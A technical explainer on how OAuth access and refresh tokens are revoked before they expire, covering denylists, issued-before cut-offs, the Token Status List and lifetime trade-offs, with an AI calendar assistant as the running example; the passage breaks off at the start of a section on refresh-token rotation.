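# Token expiry, revocation and continuous access evaluation: how access is cut off before a token runs out

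## Tokens, sessions and grants: what there is to cut off

An access token is a credential that software sends with each request to an online service, in place of a user's password. It represents a limited permission, such as reading one person's calendar, and expires after a limited time, often about an hour. Revocation is a decision to withdraw that permission early, for instance because an employee has left or the software has begun to do things nobody asked for. The decision may not take effect immediately, depending largely on which credential the administrator cancelled and whether the servers that accept it are notified. Continuous access evaluation means reassessing access when something relevant changes during a token's life. It is also the name of Microsoft's implementation.

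OAuth is the usual standard for such tokens, and it was created partly so that people could cut off one application at a time. Before OAuth, an application that wanted someone's data asked for their password and stored it, as *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains. The user could shut that application out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that relied on it. Under OAuth, each application gets its own credentials. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor, keeps this arrangement and drops features that proved insecure.

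### From consent to API call

Suppose Ana keeps her appointments in Google Calendar and signs up for an assistant that rearranges meetings. In OAuth's terms, the assistant is the client. Google's authorization server is the issuer, which creates tokens and can revoke them. The Calendar API, the interface through which programs read and change the appointments, is the resource server, and it decides whether to serve each request. Google runs both servers here, but Hardt and colleagues also allow separate parties to run them. A single issuer may supply tokens for many resource servers, and a revocation then has to reach each of them.

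The steps below follow Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps*, a guide for developers.

1. The assistant sends Ana's browser to the issuer, with its own client ID and the scope it wants. A scope is a named slice of permission. The one for reading and changing appointments is "calendar.events", which Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants* glosses as "View and edit events on all your calendars".
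2. The issuer checks whether Ana is already logged in, asks her to log in if not, and shows her the assistant's name and the access it wants. Ana agrees. The issuer records her consent against the assistant's client ID, and that record is the grant.
3. The issuer sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, a temporary credential. The assistant exchanges the code with the issuer for an access token and a refresh token.
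4. The assistant sends the access token to the Calendar API with each request. The API validates the token and, if it is good, returns or changes the appointments.
5. Once the access token has expired, the API answers with an error. The assistant presents the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token, whether or not Ana is at her desk.

(The OAuth specifications use "authorization grant" for the credential that a client exchanges for tokens, such as the code in step 3. Here "grant" always means the recorded permission.)

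In Google's sample response, the access token lasts 3,920 seconds, a little over 65 minutes. The refresh token has no end date in that response, because Google reports one only when the user has consented for a limited period. Google tells developers to keep refresh tokens in long-term storage. A web application has to request this standing access explicitly. Google's *为网络服务器应用使用 OAuth 2.0*, the Chinese edition of its guide for web-server applications, calls the setting "offline" and gives backup services and scheduled jobs as examples of software that needs it. A calendar assistant that works overnight also needs it.

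OAuth also changed when access is decided, and this causes most of the trouble with revocation. Hardt and colleagues contrast it with the older practice, in which each resource server checked the current policies on every call to decide whether the client had permission. With OAuth, the issuer evaluates policy only when it creates a new access token, and the resource server only validates the token. For Ana's assistant, that policy evaluation happens about once an hour. If her employer changes its mind ten minutes after a token is issued, the basic protocol doesn't require another policy check until the assistant requests a new one.

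### What the credentials are, and who checks them

Ana's access token is a bearer token, which means it works for anyone who holds it, with no further proof of identity. Someone who copies it out of a log file can use it just as the assistant does. Extensions to OAuth can tie a token to a cryptographic key that the client holds, so that a copy is useless without the key. Google supports one of these extensions, DPoP, but only for refresh tokens, so the access token is still a bearer token even when the client uses DPoP.

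"Bearer" describes who can use a token, not what the token contains. The contents determine whether the issuer is involved in later requests.

An opaque token is a random string that only the issuer can interpret. The resource server sends the string to the issuer, which looks up whether the token is still valid and replies. Microsoft notes in its developer guidance that this adds a network round trip to every API call. The benefit is that the issuer can change its answer at any time.

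A JWT, or JSON Web Token, contains claims about who the user is, what the client may do and when the token expires. The issuer signs the token, so the API can check it alone using the issuer's public key. Microsoft's identity service for organisations, Entra ID, mainly issues JWTs, which by default expire 60 to 90 minutes after issue. The API stays fast because it doesn't have to call the issuer during that time, but for the same reason it isn't automatically updated if the issuer changes its decision. The client uses both token formats in the same way. Hardt and colleagues forbid clients to depend on reading an access token, even if its structure is readable.

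The assistant holds both of Ana's tokens on its own machines, usually with the refresh token in a database. It sends the access token to the Calendar API, which checks it alone or with the issuer's help. The refresh token goes only to the issuer. The issuer keeps the grant in its records and checks it before issuing more tokens.

A browser session is a site's own record that a user is logged in, and the browser usually holds a cookie that points to that record. Ana may well have two relevant sessions, one with Google and one with the assistant's website, where she changes her preferences. Each site checks its own cookie. When the assistant calls the Calendar API at three in the morning, it sends the access token and no cookie, so the API doesn't check either session.

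### What an administrator can revoke

"Revoke her access" could refer to any row of this table. The right-hand column assumes that the issuer cancels only the item in the left-hand column and that the Calendar API receives no separate notice.

| Cancelled | What stops | What stays untouched in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | That one token, wherever the resource server asks the issuer about it | The refresh token and the grant: the assistant fetches a new access token and carries on |
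| Refresh token | New access tokens from that refresh token | A JWT already in the assistant's hands, until it expires; the grant; any other refresh token under the same grant |
| Grant | All renewals under it, until Ana consents again | A JWT already issued; Ana's sessions; her other applications |
| Session with Google | Ana's use of Google in that browser | Everything the assistant holds |
| Ana's user account | Her logins, and renewals in her name | A JWT already issued; her session on the assistant's own website; the assistant's access to other people's calendars |
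| The client application | New consents and renewals, for every user of the assistant | JWTs already issued; Ana's account and her other applications |

Issuers often cancel more than the table row an administrator picks. *Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, 2013) standardised the address to which a client sends a revocation request, but how much the request cancels varies by issuer. When an application revokes an access token at Google, Google also revokes the matching refresh token. At MyFitnessPal, a diet-tracking service, revoking either token also revokes the other, according to its partner documentation. The identity software described in Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* invalidates every token the client holds for that user and deletes the stored authorisation record, so a request to revoke one token removes the grant.

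Revoking a token can also end more access than people expect. If a developer asks for it, Google merges the permissions a user has given to one of the developer's projects at different times, even through different clients. Say that Ana allowed the assistant's desktop program to edit her calendar and later allowed its mobile app to read her files. Revoking a token for the combined grant ends both permissions. This is useful to an administrator in an emergency, but less useful to a developer who wanted to drop only one permission.

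The session row is probably the one most people get wrong, because "log out of all devices" sounds as if it cuts off everything. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that ending a browser session does not stop a Google refresh token from working. The token stops working if the user removes the application, if it goes unused for six months, if it covers Gmail and the user changes their password, or if the account has too many live refresh tokens. Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant token has been expired or revoked*, a software vendor's article, gives much the same list and puts the limit at 100 live refresh tokens for each user and application. Google Cloud is an exception, because its administrators can set a session length of between 1 and 24 hours, after which renewals fail for any application with the Cloud Platform scope. Ana's assistant has only a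 calendar scope, so the setting would not affect it.

In *Google Account session persists even after revoking all active sessions*, a post on the forum of the AI coding tool Cursor, a user reports that Cursor kept making authenticated requests after they revoked every session in the Google account they had used to sign in. This is a single unverified report, and the most likely explanation is that Cursor had started its own session at login, which Google's settings page does not control.

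A password change also cuts off access unevenly. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes revoking tokens for "certain products" and names applications with access to mail. For those applications, both access tokens and refresh tokens stop working. However, a mail connection already open over the IMAP protocol lasts for the life of its access token, usually an hour, and scripts built on Google's Apps Script platform keep their access. The page does not name calendar access. An administrator who only resets Ana's password should expect the assistant to keep running.

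Not every assistant depends on a user's account. Google also offers service accounts, which belong to an application. The application signs a request with a private key, receives an access token and calls the API on its own behalf, without a consent window or browser session. If Ana's employer had set up the assistant this way and shared her calendar with it, disabling Ana's account would leave the assistant's credentials intact. The administrator would have to disable the service account or remove its key.

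### Revocation delay

Revocation delay is the time from the decision to revoke a token until the last resource server refuses it. The first part, propagation, is the time it takes for notice of the revocation to get from the issuer to the place where a server would look for it. The second part, enforcement, is the further time until the server acts on that notice.

Both kinds of delay occur in ordinary products. MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens* describes a propagation delay, in which the company's servers may accept a revoked token for "a brief period" while the revocation spreads to all caches and data stores. In *How long does it take to invalidate a revoked token*, a question on a Google Cloud forum, Smith reported that revoked tokens sometimes worked for about 7 more seconds, and the reply attributed this to copying between database servers. *Why does revoking access not work immediately*,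 from the messaging service PubNub, describes an enforcement delay. PubNub's authentication servers keep a valid token in memory for 60 seconds, so a client that is actively using a token may keep its access for up to a minute after the revoke request.

The two add up. A service with 7 seconds of propagation and a 60-second memory could accept a revoked token for as long as 67 seconds. With several resource servers, the slowest sets the figure. If *pᵢ* is the propagation time to server *i*, *eᵢ* its enforcement time and *r* the time the token had left when the decision fell, then

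D = maxᵢ min(*pᵢ* + *eᵢ*, *r*)

provided that every server respects the expiry time. An average over servers would be the wrong measure, because whoever holds the token can go to the one server that still accepts it.

For a JWT at a server that never learns of revocations, *pᵢ* is infinite and the delay is *r*. With Google's sample lifetime of 3,920 seconds and a revocation ten minutes after issue, an API that checked only the expiry time would keep serving requests for another 55 minutes and 20 seconds. An early draft of the revocation standard from the IETF, the body that standardises OAuth, listed three remedies for self-contained tokens: a call to the issuer on every request, notices pushed to the resource servers, or short lifetimes. Short lifetimes work only if the administrator has also blocked renewal, because a client with a valid refresh token can get a new access token when the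 old one expires.

South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that an AI agent is an OAuth client like any other. But an agent chooses its own actions, and at two calls a second it could make 134 more changes to Ana's calendar in those 67 seconds. It may also be working through a long task with nobody watching who could stop it by hand before the revocation takes effect.

Revocation delay starts when someone decides to revoke access. If a thief copies the assistant's refresh token on Monday and the administrator notices on Thursday, the thief has had three days of access, even if every server then refuses the tokens within a minute. No token design shortens those three days. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token alone, but it does not help anyone notice the theft.

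## Why a signed token keeps working, and what a denylist changes

An API that checks JWTs by itself will accept a valid one until it expires, even if the issuer has since disabled the user's account. waiting-for-dev's *A walk with JWT and security (I)* (2017) describes a dispute among developers over whether revoking a JWT makes sense or defeats the purpose of a token that a server can check alone. The usual remedy is a denylist, a list of revoked but unexpired tokens that the API consults. A denylist takes up little space, but it only works if each API server has a recent copy or can reach the original.

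### What the API checks

OAuth did not originally prescribe a format for access tokens, so issuers invented their own JWT layouts. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (RFC 9068; Bertocci, 2021) set out a common one. Duende Software, which sells identity software, says in *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) that every major identity provider now supports this layout. An issuer that supports it may still use another by default, so you may want to decode one of your own tokens to check.

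Suppose that the issuer behind Ana's calendar uses this layout, and that her assistant fetched a token at 9:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. Decoded, the header and the claims look like this:

```
{
  "typ": "at+jwt",
  "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "key-7"
}
{
  "iss": "example-issuer",
  "sub": "ana-5ba552d67",
  "aud": "calendar-api",
  "client_id": "meeting-assistant",
  "scope": "calendar.events",
  "iat": 1791363600,
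  "exp": 1791367200,
  "jti": "dbe39bf3a3ba4238a513f51d6e1691c4"
}
```

The claims identify the issuer (iss), the user (sub), the intended API (aud) and the client. The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970. This token was issued at 9:00 (iat) and expires at 10:00 (exp). The jti identifies this one token. RFC 9068 requires all of these claims except the scope. A signature covers the header and the claims, so nobody can postpone the expiry time without invalidating the token.

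When the assistant sends the token, the API goes through the checks that Bertocci lists:

1. It confirms that "typ" marks the token as an access token. Otherwise someone could substitute an ID token, a similar JWT that tells a client who has logged in.
2. It decrypts the token, if the issuer encrypts tokens for this API.
3. It compares "iss" with the name of the issuer it expects. The two must match exactly.
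4. It looks for its own identifier in "aud". A token for a mail API fails here.
5. It verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, and rejects any token that gives its signing algorithm as "none".
6. It confirms that the current time is before "exp". It may allow some leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes.

The API has to get the public keys from the issuer, but the keys are the same for every user and the API can keep a copy. It doesn't ask the issuer about Ana or this token at any step.

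If Ana's employer disables her account at 9:10, the token still passes all six checks until it expires at 10:00. At two calls a second, that leaves time for 6,000 more calls. With five minutes of leeway, the token works until 10:05.

RFC 9068 requires an expiry time but sets no maximum. The sample token in the standard lasts about 245 days, though it only illustrates the format. Long lifetimes do occur in practice. Auth0's *Revoke Access to APIs Using Application Grants* describes a case in which a company gives a business partner a one-month token and then lets the contract end. Deleting the grant prevents the partner from getting another token, but the existing one works for the rest of the month. Auth0's tokens last 24 hours by default, and it advises customers to choose the shortest lifetime they can.

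After the six checks, the API decides whether the token's scope covers the call. Bertocci lets it also consider other available information at this point, which is where a revocation check would go. Some deployments have no such check. In *JWT access tokens and the revocation endpoint*, a 2020 post to the OAuth working group's mailing list, Jim complained that where services use JWTs as sessions, active tokens often keep working after the user logs out.

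### Refusing a token before it expires

An API can compare several things to decide that a correctly signed, unexpired token is no longer good.

| Method | What the API compares | The least it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist | The jti with a list of revoked tokens | One token |
| Issued-before time | The iat with a cut-off time stored for the user | One user's tokens for one client |
| Token version | A number in the token with the user's current number | One user's tokens |
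| Key rotation | The signature with the issuer's current public keys | Every token signed with that key |
| Token Status List | The token's own position in a published list | One token |

The administrator also has to revoke the refresh token, because a newly issued access token would pass every comparison in the table. The administrator should revoke the refresh token first, or the assistant could use it to get a new access token between the two steps.

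To revoke a token with a denylist, the issuer adds the token's jti and expiry time to the list, and each API looks for the jti after checking the signature. Once the token has expired, the issuer can delete the entry, because the API would refuse the token anyway. waiting-for-dev's *JWT revocation strategies* (2017) calls this the simplest way to revoke individual tokens. Auth0's *Adding JSON Web Token API Keys to a DenyList* (March 2015) described the method two months before the IETF published the JWT standard.

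The issuer should keep a denylist entry until the token's expiry time plus the longest leeway of any API (step 6). If a token expires at 10:00 and the issuer deletes its entry then, an API that accepts the token until 10:05 will accept the revoked token again for five minutes.

The number of live entries is the rate of revocation multiplied by the average time the revoked tokens had left. With 5,000 revocations an hour and one-hour tokens, that is at most 5,000 entries, and about 2,500 if the revocations fall evenly over the tokens' lives. Each entry takes 24 bytes, 16 for a jti like the one above and 8 for an expiry time, so 5,000 entries take 120 kB. The list takes more space in a program's memory because of the data structure's overhead, but any server has room for it. Token lifetime affects the size more. At the same rate of revocation, 24-hour tokens could leave up to 120,000 entries,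 or 2.9 MB, and 30-day tokens up to 3.6 million, or 86 MB.

Wix Engineering's *Revocable User Sessions with (Probably) No DB Access* (2019) proposes shrinking the list further with a Bloom filter, an array of bits that all start at 0. To add an identifier, the server runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the array, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an identifier, it computes the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, the identifier is certainly not in the filter. If all of them are 1, it is probably in the filter, although other entries may have set the same bits. The filter never misses an entry it holds, but it sometimes makes the server refuse a good token. With *m* bits, *n* entries and *k* hash functions, the chance of a wrong refusal is roughly

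p = (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With 10 bits per entry and seven hash functions, a Bloom filter's false-positive rate is about 0.8%. Wix Engineering also uses 10 bits per entry, which takes 12.5 kB for 10,000 daily users.

For 5,000 entries the filter would take about 6 kB instead of 120 kB, and I doubt that saving is worth refusing one good token in 120. Deleting an entry is also awkward because entries share bits. Wix Engineering suggests emptying the whole filter once a day, reasoning that sessions last a day. That is safe only if all sessions end when the filter is emptied. Otherwise, a session that began at 22:00 and was revoked at 23:00 would become valid again at midnight and stay valid until 22:00 that day. Keeping the old filter for one more day would fix this. The article is a thought experiment, and its author says that Wix does not work this way.

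**Issued-before times.** Using a denylist also requires the issuer to look up the jti of every live token Ana's software holds. RFC 9068 requires a jti in each token but doesn't require the issuer to keep a record of it. An issuer without such a record can instead store a cut-off time for Ana, such as 9:10, and the APIs refuse any token with her identifier and an earlier iat. If Ana logs in again at 9:30, her new token works. This suits a "log out everywhere" button, but it can't log out her lost phone without also logging out her laptop. Because the token also contains the client ID, the issuer can limit the cut-off to Ana's use of "meeting-assistant", which would stop the assistant without affecting her other software.

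The issuer can drop the cut-off once every token issued before it has expired, so this list also stays small. The method does depend on clocks. The times in the example are whole seconds, so a token issued in the same second as the cut-off could have been issued before or after it, and it is safer to refuse those tokens too.

NHIMG, a publisher on machine identities, suggests keeping a version number for each user or session. The issuer puts the current number in each new token and raises it to invalidate old ones. This avoids the trouble with clocks. However, RFC 9068 doesn't define a claim for this number, so the issuer and every API have to agree on one. Each API also needs the current number for every user whose token it sees.

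**Key rotation.** If the issuer withdraws a public key, every token signed with the matching private key fails at step 5. waiting-for-dev points out that logging out one user this way would log out everyone else too, and recommends it only when there is reason to think the key has leaked. A denylist doesn't help against a leaked key, because the thief can sign new tokens with any jti.

To revoke tokens by changing keys, the issuer must remove the old public key, and each API goes on accepting that key until it refreshes its own copy of the keys. Issuing a new key is not enough, because Bertocci explains that APIs have to accept a signature from any key the issuer publishes. During routine key rotation, issuers leave the old key up until the last token signed with it expires. Removing a key early also causes a rush of renewals. A million clients with one-hour tokens normally renew at about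 280 a second, but after a key is withdrawn, each client renews at its next call.

### The Token Status List

A denylist usually works only within one company's systems, because there has been no standard format for it. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines one that another organisation's API could also read. The IETF's steering group approved the draft on 4 June 2026 and passed it to the RFC Editor to prepare for publication, according to the draft's IETF history page. The latest revision, number 21, is in its first edit and has no RFC number yet.

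The issuer gives each new token a position in a list and writes that position into the token, along with the address of the list. The list is an array with 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits for each token. With one bit, 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. Two bits allow a "suspended" status, which an administrator could use to pause an assistant's token while checking what the assistant has done. The issuer compresses, signs and publishes the array.

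An API first validates the token in the usual way. It then fetches the list or uses its stored copy, checks the list's signature and dates, decompresses it and reads the token's entry. Because the list covers many tokens, its host doesn't learn which one the API is checking. Because the list is signed, an outside company can host it without being able to alter it undetected.

At one bit each, a million tokens take 125 kB before compression. Looker and colleagues calculated sizes after compression and compared them with a compressed list of 16-byte identifiers for the revoked tokens only:

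| Share of a million tokens revoked | Status list | List of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 442 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| 0.1% | 2.2 KB | 16.4 KB |
| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |

These figures leave out signatures and other surrounding data. With 5,000 of a million tokens revoked (0.5%), the status list would be between 2.2 and 13.7 KB. An ordinary denylist of the same tokens is small enough for most servers, so the saving matters mainly to an API that downloads lists from many issuers or to a device with a poor connection.

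Looker and colleagues give access tokens as one use for the list, but it also covers longer-lived credentials such as digital driving licences, and perhaps suits those better. Each access token needs its own position, so an assistant that renews its token every hour uses 24 positions a day, and an issuer with a million live one-hour tokens fills a million-entry list every hour. The issuer can withdraw a list once all the tokens on it have expired.

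An issuer that adds status entries to its tokens can't assume that any API will check them. JWT software generally ignores claims it doesn't recognise, so an API without support for status lists will still accept a revoked token.

### Would ordinary sessions be simpler?

The usual objection to a denylist is that it gives up the reason for choosing JWTs. RagingCactus (2026), a commenter on Hacker News, argued that an application can't invalidate a JWT without keeping a revocation list somewhere. If the application has to look up an identifier on every request anyway, RagingCactus said, it might as well look up an opaque session ID and avoid the complexity of signatures. The comment was about browser logins, and RagingCactus accepted that signed tokens are useful in distributed systems and between machines.

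A reply to RagingCactus made the usual defence that a revocation list holds only ended sessions whose tokens haven't expired, while a session table holds every active session. Gysen, in *Why JWTs Suck as Session Tokens*, a thread on the forum of the identity company Okta, also expected the list to be much smaller than the table. Gysen wasn't worried about the list becoming unavailable, because load balancing and spare servers would handle that as they do for any other service.

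Size matters little for a single application, though the defenders are right about it. A million sessions at 200 bytes each take up 200 MB, which an ordinary database handles easily, and finding one row by its identifier takes about as long in a large table as in a small one. If the application already loads Ana's user record on every request, it can check there whether her account is disabled. The critics have the better argument in that situation, because the administrator can delete a session record and the next request fails, with no keys to manage or second list to maintain.

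The denylist's small size matters when the APIs are far apart. An API server in Tokyo that consults a session database in Frankfurt adds at least 90 milliseconds to each request, about the time light takes to make the round trip through the shortest possible cable. The Tokyo server could instead download a 120 kB denylist every few seconds and check it in memory. Copying the whole session table would also work, but the table changes with every login, while the denylist changes only with revocations.

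Bertocci notes that JWT access tokens are particularly common where different organisations run the issuer and the API. An issuer is unlikely to let outsiders query its session database, but it could reasonably give them a list of random identifiers.

The two designs also respond differently to lost data. If a session record goes missing, the server refuses the request and the user logs in again, but if a denylist entry goes missing, the server accepts a revoked token and probably nobody notices. An entry can disappear because a message got lost, a server restarted with an empty memory, or a full cache discarded its oldest data. So a server that uses a denylist should load the complete list before it accepts any requests, and the list should not be kept in a cache that discards entries when full.

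Gysen's answer about spare servers only covers a central denylist that every API queries. Such a list is up to date, but each request has to wait for it, so the JWT loses most of its advantage over an opaque token. An API with its own copy avoids the wait, but the copy may be out of date. Defenders of the denylist sometimes claim both an up-to-date list and no wait. Wix Engineering, for instance, says revocation is immediate with a filter stored on the server, but doesn't say how the scheme would work with many servers.

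WorkOS, another seller of identity software, recommends short-lived JWTs and blocking renewal when an employee leaves, rather than a denylist, in most cases. It warns against building a denylist under deadline pressure, which is sensible because a hurried one can easily have the faults above. But blocking renewal alone lets Ana's assistant keep using its current token for the rest of the hour.

Ana's assistant calls an API directly, so it is an example of the machine-to-machine case that RagingCactus accepts. Some designers of AI agent systems still prefer an online check. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, consider agents that pass part of their authority to other agents. They judge revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" if a service validates tokens entirely offline, and they accept the delay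 of a network request so that tokens can be revoked.

Their example is a travel-planning agent called Atlas, which gives narrower tokens to separate agents for flights, hotels and restaurants. The user can revoke Atlas's token as an emergency stop. An airline that receives the flight agent's token learns of the revocation only if it follows the chain of permissions back to Atlas. An ordinary denylist has the same problem, because the flight agent's token has a different identifier. Listing only Atlas's token would not stop the flight agent unless the airline also looked up the tokens from which the flight agent's permission came.

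### When the list is stale or unreachable

Suppose the calendar API runs on 20 servers, and each downloads the denylist every 30 seconds. The administrator revokes the assistant's access at 9:10. A server that downloaded the list just before then keeps accepting the token for almost 30 seconds, which is enough time for about 60 calls. That delay is short enough for most purposes.

Suppose one of the servers lost its connection to the list at 9:05, so its copy has no entry for the assistant. If it keeps using that copy, it accepts the token until 10:00, and the revocation delay for the whole API is 50 minutes, however well the other 19 servers work. This would also give someone with a stolen token a reason to disrupt the list. If the server instead refuses every request as soon as a download fails, it stops the assistant but also locks out everybody else, so a brief network fault makes the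 calendar unavailable.

A maximum age for the copy limits both problems. The last good copy was made before the decision to revoke, so a server that stops using copies older than *a* can accept the revoked token for at most *a* after the decision, or until the token expires if that comes sooner. With a five-minute limit, the disconnected server would stop accepting tokens at 9:10. However, any interruption longer than five minutes would make the calendar unavailable. An API could still let users read appointments while refusing changes, but that is a poor compromise if the appointments are confidential.

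The server also needs to distinguish a quiet period from a broken connection. A feed that contains only new revocations looks the same in both cases, so it should include a timestamped message at regular intervals, even when there are no new revocations.

The Token Status List has two recommended but optional fields that limit how long an API relies on a copy. The "ttl" is the number of seconds an API may keep a copy before it should fetch a new one, and the "exp" is the time after which nobody may rely on the list. An API can count the ttl from when it downloaded the list, which Looker and colleagues recommend because it spreads the downloads out, or from when the issuer created the list, which keeps the copy fresher. If the issuer publishes a new list every five minutes with a five-minute ttl, an API that counts from the download and fetches a list just before its replacement appears can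 miss a revocation for nearly ten minutes, compared with about five if it counts from the list's creation.

The ttl has to be much shorter than the life of the tokens. The sample list in the draft has a ttl of 12 hours and an exp 7,000 days after its creation. Those values would make revocation useless for one-hour tokens, because an API could be holding a list created before the assistant's token existed. The token's position in that list would be marked valid, since the draft advises issuers to mark unused positions that way.

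The draft does not fully specify what an API should do when it can't establish a token's status. During the IETF review in January 2026, Orie Steele, a reviewer, asked what it could mean to accept a token whose status can't be determined from the list. At the time, the draft recommended, but did not require, rejecting a token whose position was beyond the end of the list. Revision 21 requires rejection in that case, but still only recommends it when other checks fail, such as when the list has expired. Two APIs that lose access to the same list could therefore treat Ana's assistant differently while both following the standard. An administrator can check how each API behaves by blocking access to the list in a test system, waiting for the stored copy to expire, and then calling the API with an unexpired token.

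## Setting a token lifetime when expiry is the only stop

If an API has no denylist, an administrator can still cut off a client by having the issuer refuse its next refresh. The client then keeps access only until its current access token expires. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, explains that this approach lets a service interrupt the supply of new tokens without the overhead of making every access token revocable. The drawback is the delay, which depends mostly on the token lifetime.

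### What a client can do before its token expires

Suppose that access tokens last for a time *L* and that the administrator blocks renewal at a random moment. The client's current token then has anything from zero to *L* left, and half of *L* on average. If the client makes *q* calls a second, it can make

late calls = *q* × remaining life

which is *qL*/2 on average and *qL* at most. At one call a second, a 60-minute token allows up to 3,600 late calls and a 5-minute token up to 300.

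It is safer to plan for the maximum than the average, because the average assumes the client renews only when its old token expires. If Ana's assistant renews with five minutes to spare, its one-hour token always has between 5 and 60 minutes left, or 32.5 on average. A thief with the refresh token can renew every minute and will nearly always hold a token with almost an hour left.

The average wait also rises if the client holds several tokens. If the assistant has separate one-hour tokens for Ana's calendar, mail and files, issued at unrelated times, its access doesn't end completely until the last one expires. For *n* tokens of lifetime *L*, the average wait is *nL*/(*n* + 1), which is 45 minutes for these three tokens, compared with 30 for one.

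Access can last longer than *L*. If the issuer needs seven seconds to copy the administrator's decision to all its servers, a client that renews during those seconds gets another full hour. Any leeway the API allows for inaccurate clocks extends access further.

The number of late calls is only a rough guide to the harm. If each call returns 250 appointments, 300 calls return 75,000, which is probably everything in Ana's calendar. A 5-minute token therefore does little to protect data that a client can copy quickly. It helps more when each call adds to the harm, as when an assistant keeps moving meetings. A token limited to a fixed number of calls would limit that harm more directly.

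### What shorter tokens cost the issuer

If *N* active clients each renew once per lifetime *L*, the issuer handles *N*/*L* refreshes a second. The table assumes a million clients, one call a second from the client whose access is being revoked, and renewals spread evenly over time. The last column gives the share of clients whose tokens would expire during a ten-minute outage at the issuer.

| Token lifetime | Late calls, average | Late calls, maximum | Refreshes a second | Clients cut off by the outage |
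|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,800 | 3,600 | 278 | 17% |
| 15 minutes | 450 | 900 | 1,111 | 67% |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 300 | 3,333 | 100% |
| 1 minute | 30 | 60 | 16,667 | 100% |

Halving an access token's lifetime halves the average delay before withdrawn access ends, but doubles the refresh load on the issuer. At each refresh, the issuer has to look up the refresh token, check the grant and the user's account, and sign a new access token. It can't skip checking the grant and account to save time, because that check stops clients whose access an administrator has withdrawn.

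Clients that call rarely refresh less often than the formula gives. A client that calls every ten minutes and renews only when it needs to will refresh six times an hour, whether its tokens last five minutes or one minute. Because it contacts the issuer before every call, the signed token no longer saves any requests to the issuer.

### Why lifetimes can't shrink to seconds

Clients can't renew their tokens while the issuer is down. A ten-minute outage cuts off about one in six clients with 60-minute tokens, and every client with 5-minute tokens. Renewing early helps if the token lasts long enough. A client that starts trying with 15 minutes left can get through any outage shorter than that, but a client with a 5-minute token can never last more than five minutes without the issuer.

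The recovery may be harder than the outage. Ten minutes into an outage, all one million clients with 5-minute tokens are waiting to renew. If each retries every ten seconds, the issuer receives 100,000 requests a second when it comes back, 30 times its usual load. Clients should wait for longer and more random intervals after each failure.

An API whose clock runs two minutes fast will reject a 5-minute token after three minutes and a 1-minute token on arrival. Allowing some leeway after expiry solves this, but five minutes of leeway would double the life of a 5-minute token. The APIs' clocks therefore have to be accurate before an issuer can use very short token lifetimes.

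A token has to last until the final server in a chain has checked it. Suppose the assistant sends a batch of changes to a scheduling service, which queues them for 12 minutes and then presents the assistant's token to the Calendar API. A 5-minute token will have expired by then, so the service would need to get a new one when it starts the job. If an API checks a token only at the start of a request, access can instead continue after the token expires. The API may keep sending a 20-minute export long after expiry, and a shorter lifetime would not end the export sooner.

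Some programs fetch a token when they start and never refresh it, so a shorter lifetime can break them. In 2025 CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, told users of its AB2D data service that tokens would last 30 minutes instead of 60, and asked them to adapt any scripts that obtain or use tokens (*Upcoming API Token Timeout Update*, 2025). It announced the change on 26 August and made it on 29 August. A script that spent 45 minutes downloading with a single token would have stopped working after the change.

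Gupta's *Token Lifetime Best Practices* calls 5 to 15 minutes the default for 2026. That may be what specialists recommend, but by default Google's and Microsoft's tokens still last about an hour, and Auth0's last a day. Advice on lifetimes also depends on the use it was written for. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes* covers cases such as a web portal that browses data stored in another infrastructure, but it leaves out multi-step delegation, so it is a poor guide for an agent that passes work to other agents.

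### Short access tokens, long refresh tokens

Refresh tokens let people stay logged in without long-lived access tokens. *OAuth2 Refresh Tokens* describes the problem for Kanidm, an identity server. Kanidm's designers had extended login sessions from one hour to eight, but they didn't want to issue eight-hour access tokens, because a rogue user could have kept using one until it expired.

A common mistake in this arrangement is to shorten the access tokens and forget the refresh tokens. *How Entra handles token lifetimes* gives Microsoft's default refresh token lifetime as 24 hours for single-page web applications and 90 days for most others. Suppose Ana's employer uses similar settings and cuts access tokens to five minutes. A thief who copies the assistant's refresh token can exchange it for a new access token every five minutes, about 26,000 times in 90 days. The shorter lifetime limits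 the thief only once somebody notices the theft and blocks renewal.

Some issuers replace the refresh token at each renewal. If each replacement lasts a fresh 90 days, a client that keeps renewing never reaches the 90-day limit. The issuer can prevent this by giving each replacement the original token's expiry date.

Watson (2026) notes in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, an IETF draft, that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire. RFC 9700, the IETF's security guidance for OAuth, recommends that they expire after a period without use and lets the issuer choose the period. Expiry after disuse removes forgotten credentials, but it doesn't stop an assistant or a thief who renews access every hour.

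A long-lived refresh token can be a reasonable choice. CMS cut the lifetime of access tokens from ten hours to one for Blue Button, a service that lets people on Medicare share their records with applications. Its refresh tokens still work for as long as the user's permission lasts. When someone withdraws permission, the application now loses access within one hour instead of ten.

Under the NIST draft, if a person is using the application, the refresh token should expire by the time that person has to log in again. Software that works alone can't log in again in the same way, so the draft recommends other controls, such as registering the device and watching for signs of theft. It also recommends revocation and proof that the client holds a particular key, where possible. Ana's assistant needs these controls when it works overnight.

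### Refresh-token rotation

Rotation is a way to notice that somebody has copied a refresh token. The issuer gives the client a new refresh token at every renewal and stops accepting the old one. If the old one turns up again, two parties probably have copies. Here is how that could go with one-hour access tokens:

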